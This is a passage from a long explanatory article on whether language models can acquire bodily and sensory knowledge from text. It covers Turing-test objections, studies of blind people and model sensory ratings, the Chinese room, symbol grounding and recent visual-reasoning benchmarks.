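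In an even simpler test, French and Labiouse had the method rate ten common men's names and ten common women's names, once as names for a father and once as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, so names that rated highly for a father also rated highly for a mother, and "John" came first for both. The method counts how often words occur near each other but ignores how they are related, and texts that mention a father usually mention a mother too.

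This is a convincing criticism of Turney's method, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from text. A language model uses the order and wording of all the preceding text, so it can learn that "my father, John" is much more likely than "my mother, John". French and Labiouse also pointed out that hardly any page mentions banana splits and medicine together, although people can easily rate banana splits as medicine by thinking of ice cream after a tonsil operation. A program that only counts pages can't make this connection, but one that has learnt about tonsil operations and ice cream separately might.

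French and Labiouse had another argument that also applies to language models. A judge who knows about the program can try her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it gets wrong. If she has access to the model she will face, she needs only a few weaknesses that persist across conversations, however many other questions it can answer. The model's developers could then train it on those questions, and she would have to look for new ones.

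French (2012) took a softer position in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*. He described how much data had become available, including a visual and sound recording of 85 per cent of a child's waking life up to the age of three. He thought it reasonable to assume that a computer with enough such data, properly analysed, could answer questions about people's reactions, emotions and feelings. But he still expected machines to fail the test because of "unfair" questions such as the finger experiment, which have nothing to do with intelligence. He proposed abandoning the test, and imagined a machine that admits to being a computer but can still talk usefully about pain or marriage, much as an unmarried priest can counsel couples.

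French had by then published the finger experiment and its result, so a model trained on his articles could repeat the answer. He believed thousands of similar questions remained, and a judge could invent one on the day of the test.

### Mahoney's principle and possible counterexamples

Matt Mahoney's rationale for his compression benchmark answers such objections in general by suggesting that any knowledge that can be tested verbally can also be learned verbally. People usually learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person who has been told can also say what colour it is. So can a computer, and Mahoney noted that Google found more pages for "the sky is blue" than for "the sky is green".

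A variant of French's finger experiment, in which the judge makes up a new position for the hands and asks which fingers can still move, looks like a counterexample. The human player can find out in ten seconds, but no one can have told the machine because no one knew. The principle still holds if "can be acquired" means only that someone could have tried the position earlier and described the result, but not if it means that the machine can already have the answer when the judge asks. The human player didn't have the answer either and had to use her hands to find it, just as she might look out of a window to say whether it was raining. Her advantage is that she can make new observations during the test, while a machine without a body has to infer the result from what people have written about hands.

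Some tests measure behaviour that people don't know about and couldn't describe. French suggested timing how quickly players recognise "butter" as a word, which people do faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". Few people know their own reaction times, but psychologists publish the averages, so a machine could learn them from text and delay its responses to match. French also imagined placing letters in the blind spot of a player whose nose was touching the screen, but that test would need more than a typed conversation.

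Mahoney's principle is nearly true by definition, since if a player can type an answer, someone could have typed it to the machine beforehand. This makes it a weak reply to Kapor, who meant what people have actually written. How much they have written about the senses is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in people who lack a sense and in language models without any senses.

### What blind people know about appearance

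Colour is a good test case because no one can learn it by touch. But blind people can feel size and shape, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about what gives things their colours.

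Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. This association seems to have little to do with facts, and French thought questions about such associations would expose a machine. Language or some other source must have given the blind participants part of the association.

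*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. A Turing test judge who wanted to know whether a player could see might therefore learn more by asking which fruits belong together than by asking what colour a banana is.

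Knowledge of animals shows a similar pattern. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Writers often mention that elephants are huge but rarely have a reason to compare a bear with a cow. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people rated the similarity of pairs such as a crow and a dove, and their ratings matched less well for birds than for mammals or places. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study, likewise found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge but differ in fine detail, most of all about animals.

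A language model trained only on text differs from a blind person in two important ways. Blind people can touch, hear, smell and move, and can use these experiences to make sense of what others tell them about sight. The model has no such experiences to draw on, but it reads far more than any person could. By one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, and bears and cows could appear together quite often in that much text.

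### Language models' ratings across the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave three language models text descriptions of pairs of colours, tones, loudness levels, consonants, tastes or musical instruments. They asked how similar the two items in each pair were, included three human ratings as examples, and averaged ten answers per pair. They then correlated the averages with judgments from people who had seen, heard or tasted the items. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

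| Type of judgment | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sound of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The lower figures are partly due to disagreement among people. For consonants, the judgments of one half of the human participants correlated only 0.46 with those of the other half, so GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other. The models also reproduced the familiar colour wheel, which appeared when Marjieh and colleagues arranged the colours so that those judged similar were close together. They judged tones an octave apart to be especially similar, as Western listeners do.

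The three highest correlations are for qualities that can be written as numbers. The prompts gave each colour as a code for how much red, green and blue it contains, and a program can calculate roughly how similar two colours are from their codes. An octave is a doubling of frequency, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and ratios when it explained its answers. The correlations were weakest for instruments, and there is no simple formula for how similar a clarinet sounds to an oboe. The study shows that text contains a lot of usable information about perception, but some of it may come from physics and music theory, not from descriptions of what people experience.

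In another experiment, people and models chose names for 330 colours from a list of fifteen. Of the models, GPT-4 made the choices closest to people's in both English and Russian, and in Russian it separated dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do. But it gave "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. A judge using French's method could base a question on an error like that.

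The largest study of the subject, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four language models given the same instructions. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. They covered 18 features of a word's meaning. Seven, such as how exciting or pleasant something is, do not concern a particular sense or action. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

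Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Model | Main training data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
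| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text did not match people on any sense or any kind of movement. This is the best quantitative support for Kapor's claim that writing leaves out what people know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on movement either because people seldom describe it or because it depends more on direct experience.

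GPT-4's ratings were much closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with average human ratings rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4 for vision, from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can picture something, and only from 0.38 to 0.58 for movements of the feet and legs. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to GPT-4's training on images, because features closely connected with vision improved most. How closely a feature was connected with vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in how much features improved between the two GPT models, but only 26 per cent between the two Google models.

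That evidence is suggestive at best, since GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste, and attributed the advantage to better training on text. In the newer study too, GPT-4's improvement on taste is hard to explain by training on images, because pictures convey little about flavour. GPT-4 agreed with people about taste as well as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 did far worse. At least some of what GPT-3.5 lacked was probably already in the text, and a better model could learn it.

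The results for individual people also show that the loophole in French's rule matters. For vision, touch and movements of the hands and arms, GPT-4's ratings agreed with a typical person's better than another person's did. A judge who chose whichever player was closer to the average would therefore tend to pick GPT-4 as the human on these questions. She would do better to ask about hearing, where GPT-4 agreed with people clearly less than they agreed with one another.

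Other studies of word ratings also suggest that models come close to people but don't quite match them. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models were closer to people than smaller ones, but all of them differed from people more than people differed from each other. GPT-4 was closer than the newer GPT-4o. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that models improve substantially after training on some of the human ratings. This fits Mahoney's principle, because once people write down how strongly they associate words with touch or smell, those ratings are text that a model can learn from.

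In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language and whether the two can be separated at all. Tests of a few models can't settle these questions. A model's success shows that the information was in its training data, but a model that fails may have missed information that was there. The named models in these comparisons also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a minimum for what text can convey.

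### Rock climbers as judges

Word ratings capture only a very small part of behaviour, and a model could rate "rope" perfectly but still sound wrong when it talks about falling. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, tested conversation directly in a pilot study with rock climbers and ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask whatever they thought would distinguish a machine from a fellow climber. ChatGPT passed as a climber in several areas of conversation, but in one, its lack of knowledge from experience, especially bodily experience, gave it away.

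Climbers have written a great deal about how climbing feels, so the training data must include some accounts of it. Someone who has frozen halfway up a wall may remember one particular hold and a trembling leg, but a model that draws on thousands of accounts may describe only what climbers generally feel. ChatGPT's usual manner as a helpful assistant could also have made its writing more general, and a better persona prompt might have reduced that effect.

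Ordinary judges have had less success with this approach, both in the Finnish test and in the games run by Jones and Bergen. Jones and Bergen give "what does warmth feel like?" as an example of such a question. The climbers may have done better because they faced an older model, or because they knew from experience what a convincing answer would sound like. Having experienced climbers question GPT-5.2, given a good persona prompt, could help show which explanation is right.

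## Whether understanding needs a body

Some philosophers think a machine could talk about climbing exactly as a climber does and still not understand a word of it. Many people say it would need a body to understand. They may mean that a machine needs a body to learn what people know, that its words mean nothing without one, or that nothing without a body counts as intelligent. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a machine might learn to say everything people say without its words meaning anything to it, and a machine that needed a body to learn might not need one afterwards.

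### The Chinese room and the robot reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese about a story. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a man and a hamburger. A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either, and that no program is enough for understanding.

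Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

The "robot reply", which Searle heard at Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle thought anyone who made this reply conceded part of his case, that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also thought the robot's body wouldn't give the computer understanding. Suppose he takes the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him so. He follows the rules as before and doesn't know what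 the robot is looking at or doing.

Searle believed that giving a program a body adds no understanding, although people sometimes cite his Chinese room argument as proof that AI needs a body. He thought a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand, and he left open whether something made of other materials could have them.

The argument depends on what Searle would notice if he ran the program himself. In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), the philosopher Larry Hauser doubts that anyone can say, because the circumstances are so hard to imagine. They are even harder to imagine with a modern language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B uses each of its 405 billion values about once for every token it writes, so at one multiplication per second, Searle would need about 13,000 years per token. Hauser can, however, imagine that someone who had memorised the rules and used them to converse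 fluently would feel that they understood the language.

Searle can reply that speed doesn't matter to the principle. But Hauser objects that a merely logical possibility doesn't make the Turing test poor evidence of understanding. Shieber makes a similar objection to Block's lookup machine.

### Harnad's hierarchy of tests

Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument, but only against machines that do nothing except manipulate symbols. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) compares such a machine to someone trying to learn the meanings of words from a dictionary alone. Each definition leads only to more words, so some words must get their meanings from elsewhere. This is the symbol grounding problem, where grounding means the connection between a word and the thing it refers to. Harnad thinks grounding has to begin with picking things out through the senses. Someone who can already recognise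 horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges tests of machines in a hierarchy:

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as chess (the "t" stands for "toy") |
| T2 | Everything people can do in written conversation |
| T3 | Conversation, perception and physical action (the Total Turing Test) |
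| T4 | All of T3, and the internal workings of the body and brain |
| T5 | Every physical detail, down to the molecules |

T2 is a far more demanding form of the Turing test than any experiment has used. The machine must be able to correspond with people for a lifetime without anyone noticing a difference. Harnad considers fooling people in a single session scientifically meaningless, so no language model has passed by his standard. He also points out that a pen pal could enclose a photograph and ask about the blue object in it, which would defeat a computer that can't take in images.

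Harnad thinks T3, which only a robot could pass, is the right level to aim for. He asks readers to imagine learning that nine friends they have known for forty years are machines. Three pass only T3 and are unlike people inside. Another three pass T4 but are made of synthetic materials, and the last three are physically just like people. He expects readers to agree that none of the nine should lose their civil rights.

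T3 is meant to escape Searle's argument because Searle can't do everything the robot does without seeing. A robot that sees must have sensors that turn light into signals. If Searle receives only the signals, as in his answer to the robot reply, he is doing only part of the robot's work, so his failure to see doesn't show that the whole robot fails to see. If he also does the sensors' work, by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

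This is a good answer to Searle but a weak argument for T3. A language model connected to a webcam also has a sensor, so Searle couldn't do everything it does without looking either. If a webcam is enough to escape the argument, a machine doesn't need the full range of human skills to do so. Escaping the argument also doesn't show that a robot understands anything. Harnad accepts this, and says that no test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

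### Two criticisms of the Total Turing Test

Hauser finds the move from T2 to T3 inconsistent with Harnad's view of consciousness. Harnad holds that having a mind means having private experiences, and that he has no evidence anyone else has them. If that is true, passing T3 is no evidence of a mind, so it can't be better evidence than passing T2. Hauser would rather reject Harnad's view of the mind than accept that we have no evidence of other people's minds. He thinks good conversation is strong evidence of thought.

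T3 rules out more machines, so Harnad could defend it as a stricter test of ability, whatever it shows about experience. But failing T3 may have little to do with understanding. Hauser notes that the test could exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed, and that we ordinarily credit animals and children with particular mental abilities without requiring them to do everything an adult can.

Hauser also denies that T3 avoids Searle's Chinese room argument. People with blindsight respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. Searle might likewise do the work of the robot's sensors without being aware of seeing, and truthfully report that he sees nothing. If unconscious seeing is real seeing, then unconscious understanding of Chinese should be real understanding, and Searle's argument fails even against T2. If it isn't, the argument works against T3 too.

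French thinks T3 is pointless because the text test is already too hard. He imagines a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Critics object that someone might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes, although nobody could have lifted the first rock. French believes his typed questions would already expose any machine that had not lived in a body like ours. He agrees with Harnad that nobody is likely to build an intelligent machine out of symbols alone, but he thinks exchanging symbols is enough to test one.

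French's objection has held up less well than Hauser's. Language models without bodies have passed short tests, and GPT-4 rated words for several of the senses about as people do. No model has passed a long test full of French's questions, so he may still be right about the hardest version. But if one did, the text test would no longer show whether a machine had a body, and testing whether it could see or hammer a nail would require something like T3.

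### Whether words can get their meaning from text

In 1991, Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine talking coherently about objects indefinitely without having encountered any. Language models now talk well about objects they have never encountered, but he still doesn't think they understand. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argues that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding in the senses, and suggests that its success may come from properties that language has at very large scale.

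Harnad holds much the same view in 2026. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he tells two chatbots that language models "cheat" by using the words of countless people whose own words were grounded. He is as confident that the models feel nothing as he is that people and most animals feel, but he admits that this confidence comes from empathy rather than argument. He also says that people have evolved no defence against a machine that talks, because until now only humans could. Claude, one of the chatbots, fairly objects that if people's instincts about minds are unreliable when they face a chatbot, Harnad's empathy may be unreliable too.

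*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it. When a person writes that snow is white, the sentence typically comes from having seen snow and felt how cold it is. A model gets that connection from the writer and, on this account, can only damage it by making things up.

The dispute is therefore about whether a connection borrowed from other people is a real one. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text alone can be enough. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published it in February 2026. They separate several things that researchers call grounding, such as links to the senses, links between words, and agreement among speakers. What matters for meaning, they argue, is referential grounding, which connects something inside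 a system to the thing in the world that it represents. This requires two conditions:

1. The internal state carries information about the thing because of a causal connection to it.
2. A process of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

A fuel gauge meets both conditions. Its needle moves with the level of petrol, and engineers put it there for that purpose. Tree rings meet only the first, because they carry information about the tree's age but that isn't their function. In a language model, some pattern of activity might indicate that a city is in France. The pattern would be causally connected to France through people who went there and wrote about it, and training would have preserved it because it improved the model's output. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can meet both conditions without images or a body.

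The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, so one could say that the pattern's function is to track what people write about cities rather than the cities themselves. Further training on feedback weakens this objection where people reward answers for being correct. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

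People borrow meaning too. Most of us can refer to uranium without having seen any, because other people have. Harnad would answer that we learnt words like "metal" and "heavy" from experience, and can build on those. A model trained only on text has no such starting point, which is the best reason to doubt that borrowing could work for every word at once. This objection is weaker for a word like "unless", which doesn't refer to anything a person could point at. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, in which case a model can learn important parts of it from text.

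Experiments have begun to show that models can learn to connect words with their surroundings without any training aimed specifically at grounding. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the middle layers of a network gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict the matching words. This happened in two modern types of network but not in an older one. The result probably wouldn't persuade Harnad, who could say that a description of the surroundings is only more symbols.

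### Aliens, brains in vats and Stephen Hawking

In their *Nature* Comment, Chen and colleagues replied to several objections of this kind. One is that language models understand only words, which often means that the models have no representation of the world the words describe. Chen and colleagues answer that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model can describe what happens when a glass falls off a table, and what would happen to a rubber cup.

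Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, points out that this reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which the Comment doesn't address. Searle, in the room, could give the same answers about the glass and the cup in Chinese without understanding them. The reply is adequate if general intelligence means competence, but it doesn't show whether the words mean anything to the machine.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no bodies by arguing that people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that the ability to move is separable from general intelligence.

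Hawking's life supports that conclusion for an adult who has already learnt about the world. It doesn't show that anyone could become intelligent without a body, because he had spent decades perceiving the world and a childhood handling things before he needed a computer to speak. He walked and ran as a child, and steered a rowing crew at Oxford, before doctors diagnosed him with motor neurone disease at 21. He lost his voice in his forties but continued to see and hear.

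The brain in the vat is ambiguous in the same way. If it came from a forty-year-old, it has forty years of experience. If scientists grew it in the vat and never connected it to anything, it might not be intelligent. Someone who heard from the alien would probably assume that it, or whoever made it, once had senses of some kind. These examples show that we are willing to call something intelligent without checking whether it has a body, but not how it could have become intelligent without one.

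We can't tell from human lives whether understanding needs a body, because even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learnt language through touch. Harnad doubts that a person could lose every sense and still have a mind. Language models are better evidence about learning, because they learnt to converse largely from text, which shows that a machine doesn't need its own body to learn to converse. But people with bodies wrote that text, and nobody knows whether a machine could have learnt as much without their help.

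Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues missed the critics' main reason for requiring a body, which is that general intelligence depends on getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. A body is one way to get feedback, but not the only one. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, and cite the Turing test passes that Jones and Bergen obtained as proof. The other three abilities need an environment with consistent rules where the machine can act and observe the results, but that environment can be digital. For example, a program can write code, run it and get feedback on whether it works.

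Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money on the internet. It could sell small pieces of software, compare what each product earned, and change its plans accordingly. A person follows instructions to transfer money and get past checks that block bots, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan concede that a machine may need a body to acquire physical intuition, but they don't count physical intuition as part of intelligence. A critic who does count it can accept nearly all of their argument and still reject the conclusion.

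*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good evidence that people's concepts depend on sensing and moving, but not enough to conclude that a machine without a body can't have general intelligence. It also suggests that hunger and the risk of injury shaped how people plan, remember and avoid danger. A machine with plentiful computing power has never faced those pressures, so it may lack something that general intelligence requires, or it may just have a different kind of intelligence.

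## What vision adds

Most leading language models are now multimodal, meaning they take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. Harnad's pen pal could no longer expose such a machine by enclosing a photograph. Researchers can also use pictures to test abilities that a typed conversation leaves out, and the results are very uneven. The best models can usually trace a line through a tangle but often can't count the objects in a picture.

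### How a picture enters a language model

A language model works on numbers, not words. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the layers of its network combine these vectors to predict the next token. A picture can enter the same network once software has turned it into vectors too. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. The software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
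2. It lists the amounts of red, green and blue in every pixel of a patch, which makes 768 numbers.
3. It multiplies these numbers by values learnt in training to get one vector per patch, and adds information about the patch's position. Many models then run the vectors through a separate network that relates the patches to one another.
4. It converts the results to the length that the language model uses and places them in line with the vectors for the words of the question.

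From there on, the network handles both kinds of vector in the same way. To answer a question about a car's colour, the model can use the patches that show the car much as it would use an earlier sentence that mentioned a red one. Training is still mostly text prediction. The model receives a picture with its caption, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the caption's words more probable.

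The model works from the picture rather than a written description, so it can use details that nobody has put into words. But it can lose details when the picture is shrunk, which many systems do to large pictures to reduce computation. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would otherwise make nearly 47,000 patches. If shrinking blurs a small letter, the model can't recover it by reasoning later.

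A model trained only on text can receive a picture only as a description or as code. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early, text-only version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to add it again, it put the horn on the head. The model had evidently learned something from text about how the parts of an animal fit together, but it was working from coordinates it could read and could not have processed a photograph.

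Code can partly make up for missing vision. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, gives models tools to run code and inspect the images, and it includes some models without built-in vision.

### Whether pictures improve a model's text

If words get part of their meaning from sight, training on pictures might improve a model's answers even in a written conversation. Xu and colleagues suspected this, but their comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 couldn't settle the question. A controlled test would train two models on the same text, add pictures to the training of only one, and compare them on text alone.

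Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues at MIT ran experiments of this kind on small language models in 2023. Pictures helped the models learn word meanings, but almost only when they had little text to learn from. The benefit sometimes disappeared when the models could also learn from the way words occur together. Leading models are trained on vastly more text, so the results give little reason to expect that pictures make them much better at conversation, though experiments this small can't rule it out.

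### Turing-style tests with pictures

The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's group at Harvard extended the Turing test to vision. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI programs on six tasks. Three were mainly about language: captioning a picture, giving a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation. In the other three, which were about vision, participants named the main colour of a picture, named three things in it, or just looked at it while a device tracked their eyes.

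The researchers then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled answers. Each judge saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that judges identified correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Human judges, people's answers | Human judges, machines' answers | AI judges, people's answers | AI judges, machines' answers |
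|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | – | – |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | – | – |
| Three objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

Human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. The AI judges usually did much better, but the human judges beat them on colours. When GPT-4o produced the answers for all six tasks, human judges were right between 44 and 56 per cent of the time.

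These results are better evidence about the judges than about machine vision. When Zhang and colleagues laid the same eye movements over different pictures, judges did no better than chance, so they apparently couldn't tell whether a person's gaze suited the scene. A program that did little more than tally the colours in a picture fooled judges in 34 per cent of cases. Judges also could not choose a picture or ask a follow-up question. In a separate live conversation test, judges could ask anything they liked and identified GPT-3.5 every time.

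A machine can also resemble a person without seeing well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that both people and a machine take for a wolf. The machine has imitated people successfully but misidentified the dog.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were better than the average young adult at telling real faces from artificial ones when both the models and the people saw one portrait at a time.

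### Tests that people find easy

The gap between people and machines is much wider on tests with right and wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 2,876 questions that need careful looking but no special knowledge, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. A question entered the test only if three people had independently answered it correctly. Models got credit if they were right in at least one of three tries.

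*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. A third test, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, measures how well models read clocks with hands. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the latest model score on that test.

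| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, all questions | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, physical and spatial questions | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| ClockBench, reading clocks | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Su and colleagues, all questions | 100% by design | 65.6% |
| Su and colleagues, counting | 100% by design | 27.5% |
| Su and colleagues, directions and viewpoints | 100% by design | 56.5% |
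| Su and colleagues, mirror images | 100% by design | 79.7% |
| Su and colleagues, tracing lines | 100% by design | 84.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, or shared it, in every row except clocks, where the best was the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table exaggerates how often models go wrong in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for models or hard for people, and Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which their reviewers agreed unanimously. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) selected its questions less strictly. It collected elementary questions, some with pictures, each based on one that at least one of five slightly older models had answered wrongly. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to get every repeat and every closely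 related version right. Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of all the wrong answers in the study.

Clock reading has improved quickly. When ClockBench began in September 2025, the best model read 13.3 per cent of the clocks correctly, with a typical error of an hour, compared with three minutes for people. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* describes one reason for such errors. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but often fail when it stops short of it, as an hour hand usually does.

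Line tracing seems to have improved too. On *BabyVision*, a test from early 2026, the average adult scored 94.1 and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini got 83.3 per cent on tracing lines through intersections, while most other models got nothing right. By November, three of the models that Su and colleagues tested got 68 per cent or more on the team's own line-tracing questions.

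Counting has lagged behind. On *BabyVision*, the best model in early 2026 counted stacks of blocks correctly 20.5 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's score in November was not much higher, at 27.5 per cent, though that test used different pictures. In one of Su and colleagues' pictures, 106 rings have the same colour as a marked ring. Four models each tried three times to count them, and their answers ranged from 16 to 171.

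### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

A model can answer a question about a picture wrongly because it missed the relevant detail or because it drew the wrong conclusion from it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53 per cent to errors in perception, such as misjudging which way something faces, and 41 per cent to errors in inferring what the picture doesn't show, such as a motive or a hidden quantity. They attributed only 5 per cent to errors of logic.

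The boundary between the first two groups is debatable. Guo and colleagues count a missed visual cue as a failure of inference, and missed cues account for 21 per cent of all errors. If missed cues are counted as failures of perception instead, perception accounts for about three quarters of the errors.

Letting models look again reduces some of these errors. Guo and colleagues tested models on 388 of the questions with software that let the models use tools and inspect the material repeatedly. Scores rose by between 5 and 21 percentage points, though the best was still only 59.3 per cent. The models missed fewer cues and misidentified fewer objects. But they were just as likely as before to think that two things were lined up in space because they overlapped in the picture, an error that zooming in on a flat image can't correct.

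Longer reasoning is a less reliable remedy. At both medium and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 22 per cent on questions about what is within reach. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. Repeated inspection also has limits. In Artificial Analysis' test of scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, at 60 per cent.

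Counting may fail at more than one stage. In a test from *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), every model counted outlined shapes more accurately when each shape had a number on it. The numbers don't make the shapes any easier to see, so part of the difficulty is probably keeping track of which shapes the model has already counted. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), the main model read most of the labelled drawings exactly, so its wrong answers on them are more likely to come from the counting itself.

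Expectations can also override what a model has seen. One picture in Su and colleagues' test has a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto", which four models read as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tests whether a model uses what it sees. The model draws a box around each relevant object, which tests seeing, and answers the same question from a written description, which tests thinking. Pairs of altered pictures then show whether the model's answers follow what it perceived. They usually did, except when a picture contradicted a common expectation. Asking the model to locate the objects before answering corrected this, provided it located them correctly.

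*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) measured how many of a model's errors disappear when it gets better visual information, and how many disappear when a stronger model reasons from what the first one saw. Whether seeing or reasoning was the main weakness differed between models even on the same task, so no single estimate of each one's share of errors will hold for every machine.

### Whether poor vision counts against general intelligence

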